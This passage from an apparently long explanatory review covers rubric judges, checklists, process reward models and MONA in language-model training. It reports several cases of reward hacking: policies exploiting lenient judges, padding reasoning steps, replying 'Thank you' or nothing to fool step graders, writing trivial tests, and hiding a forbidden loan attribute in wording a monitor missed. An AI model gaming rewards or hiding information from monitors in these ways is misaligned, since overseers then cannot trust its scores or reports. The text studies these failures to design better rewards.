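- it recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours (weight 5)
- it explains why the first dose should be only part of the total (weight 4)

If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that applies the formula and explains the caution but never names a first dose would score (5 + 0 + 4)/14 = 0.64. If the judge accepts "start with a cautious dose" as close enough to the second criterion, the score becomes 14/14 = 1, and the policy gets no extra reward for learning to name the dose.

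### Evidence that rubrics help

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared several ways of judging medical answers. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
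| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric clearly helped, though a reference answer alone helped nearly as much as a rubric written without one. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Overall, this worked better than marking each criterion separately and adding up the weights. So the benefit may come more from telling the judge what a good answer contains than from asking it narrow questions. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may inflate the scores of policies trained that way. However, rubric training also beat training on the judge's unaided marks on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms.

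*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for separate questions. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. For each request, the model read several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored pairs of the policy's answers on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a short program could check an item exactly, its result counted for half of that item's score. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred answer for DPO.

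As a grader, the checklist judge looked mediocre. RewardBench measures how often a grader picks the better of two given answers, and the checklist judge managed 80.7% on difficult chat questions and 88.5% on reasoning. Skywork, a leading reward model, managed 89.9% and 98.1%. The trained policies compare quite differently:

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
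|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| The 72B judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| The 72B judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers obey explicit instructions, which is much the same thing a checklist rewards. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general chat quality, and their scores here are corrected for style and length respectively. The paper's title claims more than these results support, because Skywork produced the better policy on both general benchmarks.

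The last two rows are more informative about bias because they use the same judge. That judge made the policy worse on three of the four benchmarks without a checklist and improved it on all four with one. The programs explain only part of this difference, since the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. In one example, the judge graded translations of a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. When asked whether the text was Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

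It is less clear why Skywork did better on RewardBench but the policy trained with it improved less at following instructions. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that Skywork often gave very different scores to answers that differed only in wording. When asked for a sentence containing "dense", the policy wrote two good ones, which Skywork scored 33.1 and 8.0. Preferences for certain wording, like preferences for length, matter most when both answers come from the same policy.

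### Does a longer list cancel the judge's errors?

Independent mistakes partly cancel over many criteria, as they do over many answers, so the average score over 25 equally weighted criteria has a fifth of the random error of a score on one. A longer list doesn't reduce leniency that affects every criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which kind of error dominates in practice. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each domain they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. They used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation, to grade the same answers against the same rubrics.

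On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria. The medical rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so it gave a typical answer nearly three undeserved marks.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marks as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

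exploitation rate = Σ wⱼNⱼJⱼ / Σ wⱼNⱼ

Nⱼ is 1 if criterion j is newly credited, and Jⱼ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If an answer gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one weighted 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

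By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave the medical policy was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

The rate can be high even if the policy has learned no tricks. A judge may credit a borderline criterion at one checkpoint and refuse it at the next, so new credits will contain more mistakes than credits in general. The rate can also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements. But other measurements also indicate that training with the weak judge went wrong. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's score for the medical policy levelled off at about 0.38 after 250 steps and ended at 0.36. On HealthBench, the same policy climbed from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at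 31.6%. Even the weak judge taught the policy something useful, since the policy ended well above where it started.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved mark

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. The explanations fell into three types. The examples below are illustrations based on the bicarbonate rubric, not cases from the study.

| Type of failure | Share | Illustration |
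|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | It gives the dose but not the four-hour period |
| The judge supplies something the answer leaves unsaid | 34.6% | It recommends a partial dose, and the judge assumes the reason |
| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | It discusses cautious dosing in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The errors therefore have common causes, and a long list of criteria won't cancel them out. In all three types, the judge gives an answer credit for coming close to a criterion, and an answer that touches on many topics comes close to many criteria. A policy can use this habit on nearly every prompt, much like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. A rubric may leave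 less room for a judge's preference for polished answers, but it rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's leniency about coverage.

### Judge error and rubric error

A better judge can fix judge error, where a mark is wrong, but not rubric error. If the rubric omits something important or gives too much weight to something trivial, every mark can be right while the total still favours the worse answer. Viswanathan and colleagues ran into this early on, when their policy sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone.

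Rubrics can also require things nobody wants. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduce a rubric from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. It is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria require a brief answer, but also a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of the injury's technical names. A policy could hardly meet such requirements without seeing them. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, the panel gave the untrained medical policy a score of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without it. When the rubric was not in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38.

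To isolate rubric error, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the panel but took away the rubric. They used the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained policy's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average marks without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

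| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

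The fall in factual correctness is less alarming than it looks, because the proportion of false claims hardly changed as answers met more inclusion criteria. The answers made more claims, including more false ones, and the panel's instructions base the mark on the number of false claims, with the lowest mark for five or more. A long answer can therefore lose marks even if each of its claims is as reliable as before. More false claims in a medical answer are still bad for the reader.

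No physicians compared the two sets of answers, so the result rests on a disagreement between two model-based measures. The disagreement was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the cases with a clear winner. This may be because 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics goes to correctness and things to avoid.

Judge error seems to have caused more of the fall in overall quality than rubric error. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The strong judge made mistakes too, so rubric error can't explain all of the remaining fall. Mahmoud and colleagues had only one run for each combination, so the exact split is uncertain.

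### Finding the gaps before training

Listing more faults may not fix a rubric that rewards inclusion too much. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included criteria about faults. The model that wrote those criteria may not have predicted the faults that the policy would actually have. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, gives such criteria more weight by cancelling all positive credit when the judge confirms a fault. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), programs check the criteria that have definite targets, and the judge marks only the rest. That should reduce judge error, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

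A developer can look for missing criteria by attacking the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* does this with questions that the supplied evidence can't settle, so an honest answer has to acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient. One question asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19, but the evidence contains no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, on the reasoning that the lack of trials made the probability zero. An attacking model gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

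The benchmark counts a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and breaks a list of rules about what the evidence supports. Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics from the best of eleven models and 26% of those from the worst. On 45 harder tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the rules faithfully were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but this result is partly built in because the same rules define a violation.

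Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. On the harder tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correction for multiple comparisons. The absolute rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training can't, so these figures measure how weak the rubrics are, not how often a policy would find those weaknesses in training.

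Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turn the attack into a repair. Their system, RubricArmor, works on each rubric before training:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. A repair model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the changes.
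4. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

For example, an answer to a question about the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the repair adds a check that would catch the wrong continent.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The lists hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer.

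The checklist results showed that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to training, so the training runs matter more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and measured each in five ways. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with RubricArmor, compared with 30.2% with the original rubrics and 32.4% with the best competitor. The gains are modest, and GPT-4.1 judged all of them. The researchers didn't track a more trusted score during training, so they can't say whether the repairs prevent a late decline like the one under the weak judge.

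### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric Dropout hides part of an otherwise unchanged rubric. At each training step, a program removes a random share f of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase or heading that satisfies one criterion earns credit only when that criterion is kept.

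Yang, Guo and colleagues work out what this does to an answer's lead over its group. Let δⱼ be the answer's mark on criterion j minus the group's average mark, so that the lead with the full rubric is u = Σ wⱼδⱼ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

mean (1 − f) × u and variance f(1 − f) × Σ wⱼ²δⱼ²

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor (1 − f), so on average dropout roughly preserves the direction of training and only adds noise. The noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose f is 0.5 and an answer leads by 5. The lead's standard deviation is 2.5 if it comes from one criterion of weight 5, but 1.1 if it comes from five criteria of weight 1. This difference in noise might slow the learning of narrow tricks more than general improvement. But noise usually delays learning without changing the final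 result, and the researchers treat the argument as an intuition, not an explanation.

They tested dropout on Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, graded the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

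| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but reduced the decline after them. It also lowered the share of criteria that the training judge credited and Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science at the 50% setting. At 60% dropout, the late medical score fell to 27.7%, below that of the run without dropout. Smaller policies benefited too, though not at every setting.

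Many rubrics state one requirement several times, so dropping one criterion can leave a near-copy behind. Dropping similarly worded criteria as a group added another 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. Almost all of these results come from single runs.

Criteria can also be added during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds a new one every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, so the target changes before the policy has fully exploited it. On a fiction benchmark, Qwen3-4B trained this way beat its starting version 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for training on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred its stories to the starting version's 70.5% of the time. The gain over the fixed rubric may not come only from the timing, because the new method also has the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them one by one.

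Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout, since the ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Finding the peak normally takes a more trusted judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability of those answers under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

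## What happens when every reasoning step is graded?

A rubric makes feedback more detailed by scoring a finished answer on more criteria. A process reward model grades each step separately, so it can reject a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and denominator, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, so an outcome check rewards it, and training makes crossing out digits more likely. A process reward model can mark that step as wrong.

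The AI judge can grade steps incorrectly, and training also needs a rule for combining its grades into a reward. That rule can reinforce the wrong behavior even when every grade is correct.

### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Final answers were about equally accurate either way. But among solutions with right answers, human readers found mistakes in the working of 12.4% after training on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used step feedback.

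That gap overstates what grading each step achieved, because the 12.4% comes from a model that had never trained on worked solutions. The figure was 3.7% when the same training on final answers started from a model that had imitated human-written solutions. The estimates are also rough, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether a mistake had to be found by both readers or only one.

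Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step feedback on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Using a grader trained on 800,000 human step labels, they solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems. But the grader only chose among finished solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions, so it had no chance to adapt to the grader's mistakes.

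Human labels are expensive and imperfect. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong. As *PRO-Step* (2026) describes, researchers have since automated the labeling, often by having a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Such a label measures how promising a step is, so a wrong step can still score well if the model usually recovers from it. Some newer graders explain each mark before giving it. Most of this work still concerns mathematics and other formal reasoning.

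Step graders have a weaker record in training than in choosing between answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that step graders often choose better than whole-solution graders, but that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using a learned step grader makes it possible to game the reward again, which outcome checks had prevented. It instead has programs check each step against declared types, which requires a task made up of well-defined operations.

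### How the number of steps changes the reward

Suppose a grader gives +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one, and a solution has four steps, one of them wrong. The policy then splits one of the correct steps into five smaller ones without changing the reasoning.

| Rule for combining the scores | Four steps, one wrong | Eight steps, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.75 |
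| Minimum | −1 | −1 |

The solution is as wrong as before, but the sum of its step scores has tripled and their average has risen by half. Splitting the wrong step would have lowered both, so the policy gains reward by padding the steps that the grader scores highly.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw this happen in training. One of the rewards they tested was

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × v

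where n is the number of steps, k is the number the grader marks as correct, and v is the grader's final verdict on the whole solution, 1 or 0. If the verdict is 0, splitting the step as above raises the reward from 0.30 to 0.35. That looks harmless next to the 0.6 for a good verdict, but like the plausibility score in the earlier example, the step fraction determines the whole update when every attempt gets the same verdict. Over the course of training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and in 39 steps after 270, having broken simple additions into several calculations. Of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the worst policy.

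Another of the four had the opposite effect. It divides each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, then normalises the results across all the steps in the group. Take a group of two entirely correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as four. The single step earns 1, and the others earn 0.25 each. The mean of the five rewards is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised rewards are +2 for the single step and −0.5 for each of the four. A step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards:

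| Solution | Advantages of its steps |
|---|---|
| One step | +2 |
| Four steps | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 |

Training therefore makes the four-step solution less likely, although nothing in it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave this component only a fifth of the total weight, with the rest going to the final verdict. Unless they also penalised the habit, the policy still learned to put its whole solution into one step. (Some kinds of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but these formulas are not among them.)

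### Taking the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training with step graders fails mainly because it adds up the step scores. They trained a grader on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, the average score over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

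In one training example, the solution opened with three steps of planning, followed by six steps of calculation that contained mistakes. The grader reasonably scored the planning higher. Summing the step scores then made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

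Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Here is how the two rules treat a solution with one bad step, before subtracting the average of the other attempts:

| Step | Grader's score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores rewards the early steps of a solution that fails. Using the minimum score instead gives low credit to every step up to the mistake, as an outcome check would, and more good steps can't make up for a bad one. It also keeps the credit within the range of a single step's score, however long the solution is.

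Step count can still affect training under PURE. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other attempts' average step score once for every step. Solutions with more steps lost more, and the policy learned to write a single very long step. Subtracting the average per token instead avoided this.

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The policy in the last column also received an answer check on a tenth of the problems.

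| Starting model | Untrained | Answer check | Step scores | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone worked about as well as answer checks and needed about 30% of the training to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. However, these figures come from the best version saved during each run. Every run that used step scores alone eventually went wrong, in one case after 270 rounds. The trained model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These replies contain no mathematical mistakes, and the grader reads from left to right, so its score for the first step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

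Checking answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this. The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks from the 53.3%, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a 40-question benchmark where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks was less than one point higher than with step scores alone. The evidence from the other two models is stronger, because they gained about 2.5 points even with AMC23 excluded.

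The answer checks didn't always prevent training from collapsing either. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds despite the checks. When Cheng and colleagues kept the minimum but doubled the weight of the step scores, it collapsed after 365 rounds. Just before that collapse, the policy had started producing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and the step grader hadn't learned to penalise repetition.

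### Rewarding the look of reasoning

A policy can also raise its step scores by changing how its reasoning sounds. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The only reward was the last-step score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a small grader that estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

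To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, reworded without changing the mathematics. Rewording should preserve better reasoning but may remove a style that the grader happens to like.

| Solutions | Average score from the grader |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

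Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because hardly any of the answers were right. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

The 43% shouldn't be taken as typical. The grader was small, and the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so training had little correct reasoning to reward instead of style. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that policies exploited their judges only on hard problems. There is also no score for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so part of the drop could be because rewording lowers scores in general. That part is probably small, because rewording fixed solutions lowered the scores from a larger Skywork grader by only 0.02 on average.

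A test on fixed solutions can be misleading. Tiwari and colleagues tried four changes of style on two graders with 7 billion parameters, and none moved the average score by more than 0.04. But inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Skywork grader's score by only 0.15. A grader can barely react to style and still be bad at noticing faulty logic, which leaves a policy plenty to exploit.

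The other 7B grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was much better at detecting such assumptions, but it failed completely as a reward. Tiwari and colleagues used the grader's lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 rounds of training, the reward had reached 1.0 and accuracy had fallen to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward penalises mistakes, which a policy can avoid by not attempting the problem. The same weakness produced the empty answers in PURE.

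*VeriGate* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which using a step grader as the reward cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. Its method avoids this by using the grader only when every attempt fails. The paper also cites evidence that a fixed step grader becomes less accurate as training changes the model's solutions.

### A step grader that beat the answer key

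The best result for a step grader comes from the same *ScalePRM* experiments that produced the inflated solutions. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems and tested it on six benchmarks, most of them in competition mathematics.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Answer key | 43.9% |
| Step grader that only gives marks | 44.1% |
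| Step grader that explains each mark | 47.4% |

The lead over the answer key is 3.7 points when averaged over 16 attempts at each question, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky answers. Random rewards brought no improvement, although they did in the earlier work on the same base model.

However, the policy in the last row never received the step marks. Its reward was 1 if the grader's final verdict was yes and the answer followed the required format, and 0 otherwise, which is as sparse as a reward for matching the answer. The result is good evidence that checking each step can lead to a better verdict, but not that rewarding each step helps. The verdict may have worked better as a reward than the answer key because the grader can reject correct answers with bad working.

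Some evidence suggests that the marks themselves can help. In another version, the advantage applied only to steps marked correct in passing solutions and steps marked wrong in failing ones. This raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks to 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer key. Without a penalty on the number of steps, though, this version also led to inflated solutions, and the grader found fewer mistakes in them as they got longer.

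The grader seems to have been good enough partly because of its training labels, which came from a 32-billion-parameter model that checked each solution 16 times, with a majority vote on every step. The vote matched the researchers' own marks on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes in most of its checks.

Surprisingly, hiding the reference answer from the model that produced the labels helped. When the model could see the answer, it tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and fail sound steps in solutions that didn't. Graders trained on those labels were slightly worse at finding the first mistake in a solution, scoring 66.4 on the ProcessBench benchmark, compared with 67.5 for graders trained on the majority votes.

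The grader that explained its marks scored lower on ProcessBench than the one that didn't (65.7 against 67.5), but it trained a clearly better policy. As with the checklists, a grader's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward.

Without the format rules, the policy exploited even this grader. It learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one it could solve. The grader passed the added solution, and the reward reached its maximum within 100 rounds while accuracy on the tests dropped almost to zero. The rules prevented this by allowing only one final answer and no text after it.

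The policy trained without an answer key, but it still relied on knowledge from larger models. The grader had twice as many parameters as the policy, and the model that labelled the grader's training data was larger still. When a 14-billion-parameter model produced the labels instead, the grader's ProcessBench score fell from 67.5 to 65.1, so the method depends only partly on a stronger labeller. Rahman and colleagues tested it only in mathematics, and steps in open-ended tasks are rarely so clearly right or wrong.

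### Approving steps without seeing their results

Grading steps might also prevent errors that outcome rewards cause. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which one action corrupts the reward for a later one. A step in this paper is a whole action, such as writing a set of tests, rather than a line of reasoning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. An action at step i is chosen to maximise

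rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. An action that secretly sets up a high reward later gains nothing unless the overseer already thinks it is a good idea.

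In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example with the same expected output every time, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the tests with the program's later success. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on held-out tests. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. The researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

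In the second experiment, the policy had to summarise a loan application without mentioning a characteristic it was supposed to ignore, then decide from the summary alone. It learned to hint at the characteristic through its choice of words with ordinary training, but not with MONA. A monitor that read the summaries didn't notice the hints.

The third was a simple grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode once it sees a block go in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look a few moves ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for the trick.

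However, the approval must not depend on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the policy made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The hidden hints returned because the frozen copy responded to them too. This rules out some of the cheapest ways to produce step labels, including continuing a solution from each step and counting how often it succeeds. Such labels make step graders affordable, but they bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

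MONA also does not prevent errors within a single step. In the programming task, the policy could still write a program that just listed the expected outputs. If an overseer favours long or confident answers, MONA rewards them just as ordinary training does. It may even make the overseer's biases matter more, since the overseer's approval is now the only source of the policy's planning for later steps.

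The same restriction also limits performance. A policy trained this way won't learn plans that the overseer can't follow, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of move 37 in the second Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which an overseer wouldn't have approved because it looked like a blunder to expert players at first. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

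## Can a stronger judge tell a correct answer from a convincing one?

A judge that can't check whether an answer is right can only approve what looks right, just as an overseer who can't evaluate a plan can only approve what looks sensible. This is harder to fix with instructions than a bias toward long answers. A judge can easily see length and be told to ignore it, but telling it to penalize mistakes doesn't help with the ones it hasn't found.

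### How training selects hidden mistakes

Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts every right answer and rejects four out of five wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 are right, 56 are wrong and rejected, and 14 are wrong but accepted. Training makes the rejected answers rarer because they receive no reward. If they disappear and the other two kinds keep their proportions, 68% of the policy's answers will be right (30 out of 44), and the judge will accept all of them, including the wrong ones. Its detection rate will have fallen from 80% to zero, although the judge hasn't changed.

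On harder questions, where the policy starts at 5% accuracy, the same process raises accuracy to 21%, but the judge also accepts the 79% of answers that are wrong. The early part of such a run therefore looks successful, and the improvement is partly real. After that, right answers and undetected wrong ones earn the same reward, so the policy drifts towards whichever is easier to write.

A model's mistakes also become harder to catch as the model gets better, even if nobody trains it against a judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check solutions written by weaker and stronger models. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to catch. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that a checker without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the models writing the solutions got stronger. The checker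 also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

### People misled after training

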